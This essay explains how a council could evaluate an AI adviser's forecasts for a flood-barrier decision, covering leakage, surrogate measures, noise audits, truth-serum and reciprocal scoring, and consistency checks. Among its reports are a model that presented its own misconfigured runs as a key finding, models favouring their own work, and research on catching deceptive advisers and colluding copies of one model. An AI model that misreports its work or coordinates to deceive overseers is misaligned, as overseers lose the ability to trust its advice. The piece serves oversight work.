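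The council also needs to know what information that system had. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is serious. An AI that mostly repeats market prices would do well in a contest, but it would have no price to repeat when a city asks about its barrier. The Financial Times tested one AI system on past US interest-rate decisions, and it did only as well as the market. The council should look for results on questions where the AI saw no market price or published forecast.

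### From next month to 2060

Skill at short-range forecasting is real and lasting. Tetlock and Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters kept that rank from one year to the next. But their questions mostly resolved within a year, and few people have kept good records of forecasts over decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to score or came without probabilities.

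In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters, who had good forecasting records, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that humanity would die out by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but hardly changed each other's minds. Because nobody could score a forecast for 2100, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

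By 2025, a few dozen of the tournament's shorter-range questions had known answers, and the institute checked the forecasts against them. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so that July. Participants' near-term accuracy had no clear relationship with how likely they thought extinction was.

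Accurate short-range forecasters were spread across both camps, so we can't use the short-range record to decide which camp to believe about 2100. Those forecasters may still be better than others at long-range questions, but only the answers for 2100 could show whether they are.

There is some evidence from a longer study that forecasting skill at short range carries over to longer ranges. Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where expertise had given no short-term advantage. Before trusting the forecast for 2060, the council could check whether the AI predicts the tide gauge's readings two years ahead better than a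 straight line through past readings does. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to do so 34 years ahead.

A short-range record deserves more credit the more strongly it correlates with long-range skill. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and both kinds of skill follow a bell curve. An adviser two standard deviations above average on short-range questions, in the top 2% or so, should be only 0.6 standard deviations above average on long-range ones, which is about the 73rd percentile. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about the 95th. Nobody knows the true correlation, and one measured among people might not hold for AI systems, whose abilities correlate differently.

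The council's question also differs from contest questions because "build now" depends on conditional forecasts, such as how much flood damage the city will suffer if it builds and how much if it waits. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

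Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell the council what effect a barrier would have. Cities that build barriers tend to be those with the worst floods, so an AI could correctly predict more flooding in cities that build than in cities that don't. Someone who took this difference as the effect of building would conclude that barriers cause floods. To estimate that effect, the AI has to hold the local sea level, the height of the quays and other causes of flooding fixed while changing only the decision. AI systems can work through far more combinations of such causes than human forecasters can, and at least one company already tries this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

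### Judgement on open-ended work

Much of the work behind a recommendation is deciding which questions to investigate, what evidence to collect and which findings matter, rather than forecasting. Researchers have recently begun to test AI systems on this kind of judgement, and the results depend heavily on what they score the AI against.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments. It uses eight AI research problems, such as choosing the text a language model should learn from. The model being tested chooses an experiment, a separate AI programmer runs it and reports the result, and the model then chooses the next one, until the experiments have used 40 hours on one powerful chip. The programmer is the same in every run, so differences in coding skill should not affect the comparison.

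The final score is the solution's performance on data the model never saw. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on the same problem. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

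That is a strong result on problems with a fast, reliable measure of success. The model could try an idea, see a practice score and drop the idea if it failed. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the problems without giving the models the practice score or telling them how the result would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the models would probably compare better with people under equal conditions than the lower figures suggest.

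These results are evidence both for and against transfer. Hiding the score roughly halved both models' efficiency. But the newer model was eight times as efficient as the older one with the score visible and more than nine times as efficient without it, so whatever had improved between the two models helped in both settings.

The research group Epoch AI instead judged AI work by whether it would accept the same work from an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October that tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if a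 person had submitted it.

One of the mistakes would be especially dangerous in an adviser. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Someone who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect that the output limit was at fault.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found, in the November round, that no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking an AI whether its advice is good enough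 would be a poor substitute for outside grading. Epoch's standard is one organisation's idea of good work, but it covers qualities an automatic score would miss.

Choosing the question seems to be harder for AI than answering it. TasteVal gave the models their problems, so it did not test whether they could find worthwhile ones. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 matched the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and Anthropic's estimate of 77% for other researchers. The test measures agreement with experts, who may prefer the wrong proposal.

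Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers, so AI skill grows fastest on work that is easy to check. Such work also suits benchmarks, so published scores overrepresent what AI does best. Part of the barrier decision is easy to check, such as calculating the load on a gate. Excellent work on that part is not evidence that the AI noticed that the port's future matters more than the gates.

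### Replaying a past decision

The council could also give the AI the file on an earlier one-off decision, as it stood at the time, and ask for a recommendation. For example, London decided in the early 1970s to build the Thames Barrier, and we have now had more than forty years to see how often it closes. Replaying that decision would test the whole task, from finding the important facts in a long file to forecasting decades ahead.

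As with seed questions about the past, the AI may remember the answer, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, it has read that London closed the barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14. If an AI remembers the outcome in 40% of a set of old cases and is right in 60% of the others, it will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%, and the overseer will overestimate its skill by 16 percentage points.

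Telling the AI to ignore what happened later does not reliably work. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave a language model transcripts of company earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked what risks lay ahead. Some of its answers mentioned the coronavirus pandemic. Knowledge of the outcome can also affect advice without appearing in it. An AI that has read about a famous cost overrun may pay unusual attention to a paragraph about soft ground and give a reasonable justification.

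The file itself can contain information from after the decision. If the council gives the AI web access, for example, a page dated 1972 may include a later correction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler problem, in which the choice of questions reveals the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks an AI whether people will find alien life before 2040, and uses only questions with known answers. The answer must be yes, because a "no" would not be known until 2040.

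Removing names and dates from a file helps a little, but the AI may still recognise the project from its details, since few rivers have had a barrier with rotating gates near their mouth. The council can ask the AI to guess which project each file describes, then discard any case the AI recognises. Decisions made after the AI's training ended are safer to use, but their long-term results are still unknown. Unpublished files help only if the outcome never became public either.

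Some researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date. The Ranke-4B models, which a group in Zurich announced in 2025, include versions whose training text ends in 1913, 1929 and 1939, so it can't mention the Thames Barrier. But the world produced far less text before 1939 than it has since, and these models are small and weak by current standards. Their success or failure in a replay would be weak evidence about the much stronger system whose advice the council is considering.

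*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This second comparison treats what researchers did as the right answer, so an adviser with a better idea than everyone else's would score worse for it.

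Replays of public decisions have a similar weakness in their choice of cases, because failures leave better records than successes. The Edinburgh trams had a public inquiry, whereas a tram line that opened on budget might leave few records. Suppose 30 of 100 past projects went badly. If detailed files exist for 60% of the failures and 5% of the successes, the council will find 18 files on failures and three or four on successes. An adviser that predicted disaster every time would be right in about 84% of the replays but only 30% of the original projects. To avoid this, the council should draw cases from a full list of past decisions. It should also use the original papers instead of an inquiry's selection, since investigators tend to pick out the memos that proved correct and omit the rest.

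Even a perfect replay shows only the result of the option actually chosen. If the AI recommends that London wait, the council can still score the AI's forecasts about building, but not its recommendation to wait.

Software work offers cases where the results of both options are known. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses pairs of recorded attempts at the same task that shared a history up to some decision and then went different ways. The AI sees the task, the shared history and the two options, but not how each attempt ended. The test filters out choices that anyone could guess without context, and pairs where even the full record doesn't show which attempt did better. With games, researchers can go further by loading a saved game, changing one decision and playing on as many times as they like. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations,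 to study conditional and causal forecasts, as Alexander describes.

Tests in the strategy game Freeciv can show an overseer whether an AI confuses what usually follows a choice with what the choice causes. But the game has fixed rules and leaves out complications that a real harbour project can face, such as a lawsuit over a mudflat. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, since it would be surprising if an AI that failed in the game reasoned better about a real project.

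### Early measures of a late result

Once the council has acted, it can watch for early signs of the eventual result. Economists have a formal method for doing this when a programme's full effect takes years to appear, which Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang introduced in *The Surrogate Index* (2019).

The method needs two sets of data. In the first, analysts have followed people for long enough to know both their early measures, S, and their late outcome, Y. From this they calculate the index

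h(s) = E[Y | S = s],

which is the average late outcome among people with early measures s. In the second set, some people received the programme and comparable people did not, but only the early measures are available so far. The estimated long-term effect is the average of h(S) with the programme minus the average without it.

Athey and her colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results. The index used only employment in the first year and a half, and gave a good estimate of the programme's effect over all nine years.

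The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Among people with the same early measures, having had the programme should make no difference to the late outcome. The method also assumes that early measures and late outcomes are related in the same way in both sets of data.

Suppose past projects show that each extra point of overrun on the first contracts goes with 2.5 more points on the final cost (these figures are invented). Cities that used fixed-price contracts had early overruns of 4%, against 12% for comparable cities that did not. The index predicts that fixed prices reduce the final overrun by 8 × 2.5, or 20 points. Now suppose that fixed prices also lead builders to spend less on corrosion protection, which later adds 15 points in repairs. The true saving is only 5 points, because the early overruns, though measured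 accurately, did not reflect the effect of fixed prices on repairs.

A treatment can improve an early indicator while making the final outcome worse. After a heart attack, frequent irregular heartbeats are a sign of a higher risk of death, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. A trial published in 1991 included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on either of two such drugs died, more than double the rate among patients on a placebo, where 26 of 743 died.

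An early measure can also fail because people try to do well on it. If the council announces that it will judge the project by the first bids, contractors have an even better reason to bid low and recover the money later through changes to the design.

### What the council could see within three years

The full method is out of reach for the council, which has one barrier and no comparable city that waited. It can still ask the AI for early forecasts that follow from the same assumptions as the late ones. With invented figures, the list might look like this:

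| Early indicator | When | AI's forecast, recorded now | Later result it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of soft clay under the gates | Year 1 | 12 to 18 metres | Cost |
| Lowest sound bids for gates and foundations | Year 2 | €1.5 to €1.9 billion | Cost |
| All permits granted and land bought | Year 2 | 80% chance | Opening date |
| Share of the reserve already committed | Year 3 | Under 15% | Cost and opening date |
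| Tides high enough to close the gates | Yearly | 4 a year | Closures by 2060 |
| Flood damage and quay repairs | Yearly | €20 million a year | Cost of waiting |

The rows differ greatly in how much they can reveal. Twenty metres of extra clay would be bad news for the budget, whatever happened elsewhere. The tide count is much weaker evidence. Suppose the AI's forecast for 2060 implies four such tides a year at present, while a slower rise in sea level implies three. After three years, the expected totals are 12 and 9. If the count is exactly 12, the likelihood ratio is

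(12/9)¹² × e⁻³ ≈ 1.6,

which barely favours the AI's forecast. At this rate it would take about twenty years to reach 20 to 1. The moon's orbit also raises and lowers the highest tides over a cycle of 18.6 years, so a three-year count could rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the long-term trend. Average sea level is a better early measure, although it misses any change in storms.

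Another advantage of the clay and the bids is that the council will learn about them before it has spent most of the money. If it plans to sign the main contract in year three, it can decide now that bids above €2.4 billion will make it reconsider whether to build or wait. It should set that limit before the bids come in, because otherwise the AI, or the officials who favoured its advice, will probably find a good explanation for any figure.

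## Scoring advisers against one another

The council will wait a year or more for the first signs of how the barrier is doing, but it can ask several advisers the same question this week and compare their answers. This will at least show how much the advice depends on which adviser the council asks. Researchers have also devised ways to score advisers' answers against one another that reward honesty or identify the better-informed adviser without a known outcome.

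### Measuring disagreement

In a noise audit, an organisation measures the noise in its professionals' judgements by having many of them judge the same realistic cases separately and comparing their answers. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Daniel Kahneman describes doing this at a large insurance company, where underwriters put dollar values on identical cases. The executives expected two randomly chosen underwriters to differ by about 10%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55%, and it was 43% among the claims adjusters who set payouts. At 55%, one underwriter might charge €8,000 for a policy and another €14,000, a gap of €6,000 around an average of €11,000.

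Judges' sentences are noisy too. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

An audit with several cases can also show what kind of noise there is. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the idea to cancer treatment, distinguishes level noise from pattern noise. Level noise is the consistent differences between judges, and pattern noise is the differences in how judges respond to particular cases. Suppose three AI advisers forecast the cost overruns on two ordinary projects.

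| | Quay repair | Road tunnel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Adviser B | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Adviser C | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The advisers' averages of 20%, 30% and 40% have a mean squared distance of 67 from their mean of 30%, which is the level noise squared. Adviser C also forecasts a worse result for the quay than for the tunnel, while the other two forecast the opposite. Such differences add 200, the pattern noise squared, for a total of 267. If the council asked only about the barrier, it would see the total spread but couldn't tell whether an adviser's pessimism was general or a response to something about this harbour.

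The audit reveals only part of the error, because

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

If both projects overrun by 60%, the average forecast was 30 points too low. That error adds 900 (30 squared) to the 267 from noise, and nobody could have known about it beforehand. If all three advisers had forecast 30% for both projects, the audit would have found no noise, but the squared error would still have been 900.

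Comparing judges with one another can't reveal a bias they all share, which is easy to forget when an audit finds a lot of noise. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found large differences between people who rated research, often because they weighted qualities differently. Gender and global affiliation explained little of the variation, and the study concludes that the problem is noise rather than bias. But it could measure only the biases it had data on. If all the judges overrated fashionable topics, for example, their ratings alone would not show it.

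For advice that falls into categories, such as "build" or "wait", a common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had matched the answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose two advisers review ten past proposals. Both say "build" on seven and "wait" on one, and they disagree on two. They agree 80% of the time, which sounds impressive. But sixteen of their twenty answers are "build", so two answers drawn at random would differ only 34% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.337, or about 0.41.

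People can raise alpha by agreeing on how to judge. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), experts rated the neutrality of AI-written news answers under a detailed written standard, and alpha reached 0.72. When experts disagreed during the labelling, the researchers looked for ambiguity in the standard and revised it. The result shows experts can apply the standard consistently, but a clear standard can still leave out something important. The researchers also warn that two AI models may agree with each other and both disagree with an expert.

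### Agreement with an expert board

IBM's Watson for Oncology shows how people can read too much into agreement with experts. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained the system to recommend treatments. Survival takes years to measure, so many hospitals tested Watson by concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of their own specialists.

A 2018 study compared Watson with the tumour board of a hospital in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% concordance. The researchers counted a match if the board's treatment was anywhere among those that Watson recommended or listed "for consideration", so a longer list would have made a match more likely. Concordance was 73% in the first comparison. The board then reconsidered the mismatched cases, without seeing Watson's advice, because new treatments had appeared since its original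 decisions. That was a fair reason to reconsider, but reviewing only the mismatches could raise the figure but not lower it.

The study showed that Watson's list usually included a treatment these specialists would choose. It had no data on whether patients who followed Watson's advice lived longer, and it couldn't establish who was right in the remaining 7%, about 45 cases. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from Watson. In one test case, Watson suggested giving a patient who was already bleeding badly a drug that can cause severe haemorrhage.

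If the council's AI agreed with the city's engineers on 93% of past harbour works, the council could reasonably let it draft advice on the next quay repair. But the engineers are themselves untested on the barrier, so the council would learn more from their disagreements with the AI than from the agreement rate, especially if outside specialists judged those disagreements without knowing which advice came from the AI.

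### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

If advisers earn credit for agreeing, anyone who privately holds a minority view has a reason to hide it. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT published a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that removes this temptation. Each adviser answers the question and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. An adviser who gives answer k receives

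ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ),

where xₖ is the share of the panel that gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of all the predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the adviser's own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the panel predicted. The second, summed over all the answers, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose the council asks ten advisers whether the gates will close more than ten times a year by 2060. Four say yes, and each predicts that 40% of the panel will say yes. Six say no, and each predicts that 10% will say yes. The geometric means of the ten predictions are 17.4% for yes and 76.5% for no.

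| | Share of panel | Answer score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | ln(0.40/0.174) = 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| No | 60% | ln(0.60/0.765) = −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.55 |

"Yes" wins even though most of the panel said no. Advisers can expect to score best by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes expects more people to say yes than someone who believes it is no does. The panel's average prediction includes the lower figures from people who believe the answer is no, so someone who believes it is yes expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and the same reasoning applies to "no".

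The proof assumes that advisers start from the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and expect everyone else to be honest. It also assumes a panel so large that no single answer changes the shares, and a panel of ten is too small for that. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, concede that real data are unlikely to satisfy these conditions, so they tested whether the method works anyway. They showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Some participants could win $25 for a high truth-serum score. These participants claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group did, and about as many real ones, even when the researchers also paid ten cents for every item they claimed to know.

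The participants knew whether they recognised a term, so the experiment tested their honesty, but ten honest advisers may all be wrong about 2060. Prelec and others later proposed using the same comparison to find correct answers. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the group predicts that 75% will. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg tend to know that others get it wrong, so the correct answer, "no", is more common than predicted. This method works when a minority knows the answer and understands the usual mistake, but there may be no such minority in the case of the barrier.

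### Predicting another team's forecast

Forecasters can also earn money by predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that organisers later used in the tournament on human extinction. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to do careful, unbiased research, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

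The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median person scored −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which covered forecasters' full ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes.

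In an earlier exercise, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams also forecast far too few deaths. Their pooled forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for all of 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September.

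The teams could still have ranked the policies correctly, since people can underestimate an epidemic yet know which measure would slow it most. Later studies supported the teams' low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

Reciprocal scoring also gives advisers no reason to use information that only they have. Suppose one AI finds a forgotten survey showing that the harbour bed is sinking. If the other team is likely to miss it, the AI will score better by forecasting as though the survey did not exist. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the survey, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But 50 copies of one AI model would probably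 all find it or all miss it.

### Ranking advisers by who predicts whom

An overseer who can't judge the advisers' answers can still check how well the advisers predict each other's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) builds on the idea that someone with more information can often predict a less informed person's answer, but not the reverse. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, the ratio of the two radii, but the answer is four because following a curved path adds a turn. Someone who knows this can predict that others will say three, while someone who says three will probably expect everyone else to say the same.

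A layperson can turn this into a simple test. The council asks two AI systems for the chance of frequent closures, then asks each to predict the other's answer. Suppose A says 70% and predicts that B will say 40%, expecting B to overlook the sinking harbour bed. B says 40% and predicts that A will say the same. Only A predicted the other's answer correctly, so the council ranks A higher.

The test assumes that both systems answer honestly and start from the same beliefs. An adviser could beat the test by predicting the other's conventional answer and giving a random number as its own. An adviser with sincere but baseless views would have the same advantage if it knew the conventional view well.

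For this reason, Qiu and colleagues score only the advisers' main answers, with the help of a separate AI model that can be much weaker. The weak model estimates how likely another adviser's answer is, both before and after reading the answer being scored. The score is

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer),

added up over the other advisers. If reading A's report raises the probability of B's report from 10% to 30%, A earns ln 3, or about 1.1.

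The method exposed deception well in experiments with models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An ordinary AI judge, which rates each answer, did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. The new method still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the weak model. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak model can't solve the problem alone, so it depends heavily on what it reads, and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions.

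The results are less encouraging for a decision like the barrier. Models' average scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.75 or more across topics in mathematics, physics and biology, but the correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and was negative for general knowledge. These averages also cover many questions. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was at most 0.19, and it fell below zero with the larger evaluating models. Correlations with right-or-wrong results tend to be low, and the best ordinary AI judge reached only 0.24, but the council has a single recommendation to score, so it can't average over many answers.

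### When AI advisers make the same mistakes

All these methods work best when advisers bring separate information. Copies of one model add very little, as the ransomware panels showed when one model played several experts. The council could run into the same problem if it hired three consultancies and they all used the same AI system.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes, partly because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are substantially more likely to give the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall, or if they share a developer or base architecture. Shared training may not explain all of this, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models may give those answers more often. Either way, a council that picks the most accurate systems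 may end up with ones that make similar mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which model was right.

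*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. The figure probably overstates how much faulty reasoning the models share, because a surprising event makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would make the same error if it didn't happen.

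Even so, extra models add little. If three models make errors of equal size, averaging their forecasts reduces the squared error by about 15% when the errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 67% when they are independent. The council can measure how much its candidate systems' errors overlap by giving them the same seed questions and counting how often they miss in the same direction. It may learn more from one AI system, a coastal engineer and a wave-tank model of the harbour than from ten AI systems.

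### Settling on a wrong answer

Because peer scoring doesn't use the truth, advisers can earn high scores by settling on the same false answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same figure for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it reaches the same figure, the others can win only by doing it too.

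Forecasters with a friend on the other team could also agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, using more than two teams, scoring people against randomly chosen opponents and monitoring how they reach their forecasts. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated that the differences were small.

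Secrecy is much weaker protection against copies of one AI model, which can coordinate without communicating because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Qiu and colleagues' proof covers one deceptive adviser among honest ones. In one of their tests with four advisers, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the panel. A smaller evaluating model did better, although its results were mixed when three of the four advisers were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues recommend a large, varied panel, which could include people.

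The council can also mix in seed questions and score the answers to those against the truth. As long as the advisers can't tell which questions these are, giving a convenient shared answer may lower their scores once the results are known.

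## Checking an adviser for consistency

A council can check an AI adviser's answers against one another, even with no other adviser for comparison. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that the gates will close more than ten times in 2060 and, in a separate conversation, a 40% chance that they will close ten times or fewer. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. The council learns this decades before 2060, but it doesn't know which figure to change.

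### Questions whose answers must fit together

A consistency check needs several related questions and a rule that the true answers must obey. The overseer has to know the rule but not the answers, so somebody who knows nothing about tides can run checks like these:

| Check | Questions for the AI | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | More than ten closures in 2060? Ten or fewer? | The chances add up to 100% |
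| Nested events | More than ten closures? More than twenty? | The second chance is no higher than the first |
| Monotonic quantity | Total closures since opening, by 2050 and by 2060? | The total never falls |
| Conjunction | Frequent closures (70%)? Late opening (60%)? Both? | The chance of both is between 30% and 60% |
| Conditional | Sea rises over 40 cm? Frequent closures if it does? Both? | The first two chances multiply to give the third |
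| Paraphrase | The same question in other words? | The answer stays the same |
| Irrelevant detail | The same question, plus a remark about the weather today? | The answer stays the same |

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats the paraphrase check as a precondition for the other checks. If a model's probability for an event changes with the wording, the other rules have no single probability to apply to.

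The questions must match exactly. "More than ten closures in 2060" and "more than ten closures in some year before 2060" are different events, so an AI can give them different chances without being inconsistent. The original forecast, more than ten closures a year "by 2060", could mean either, so the council should settle its meaning before running any checks.

### Turning a contradiction into a sure loss

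Suppose we ask the AI about the number of closures in 2060 in three separate conversations. It gives a 70% chance of more than ten, a 40% chance of eleven to twenty, and a 20% chance of more than twenty. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to only 60%.

A port official takes the figures as fair prices and agrees to buy or sell, at those prices, tickets that pay €100 if the event happens. A colleague sells the official the "more than ten" ticket for €70 and buys the other two for €40 and €20, leaving the official down €10. If the gates close more than ten times, the official collects €100 on one ticket and pays €100 on one of the other two. If they close ten times or fewer, nobody pays anything, so the official loses €10 either way.

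Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it fits a single probability distribution. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that a search for the best possible Dutch book therefore covers everything the rules of probability imply about a given set of answers. A computer can do this search quickly.

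The guaranteed profit also measures how bad the contradiction is. The colleague won €10 on tickets worth €300, or 3.3 cents per euro staked. This matches the smallest adjustment that would make the answers consistent, which is 3.3 percentage points each. Lowering the 70% and raising the other two by that amount gives 66.7% = 43.3% + 23.3%.

A repaired figure may still be worse than the original. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Averaging the two makes both figures 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and averaging made it wrong.

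### Chess engines, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr first set out this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), as a way to test AI systems that outperform people. Their clearest example was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. Nobody can tell whether its evaluation of a difficult position is correct, but even a novice knows that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning.

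Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Among 200,000 pawnless positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Another test had Leela play its own recommended move in 400,000 positions, which should barely change the rating because the rating already assumes good play. In one position from a master-level game, the estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after the move. Failures were three to seven times rarer when Leela searched eight times as many continuations. A search aimed at finding failures found up to nine times more of the serious ones than random sampling.

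GPT-4 did much worse at forecasting. The researchers counted a violation as strong if, for example, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-4 had strong violations in 11% of negation checks, 16% of monotonicity checks and 59% of checks using conditional probabilities. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase check.

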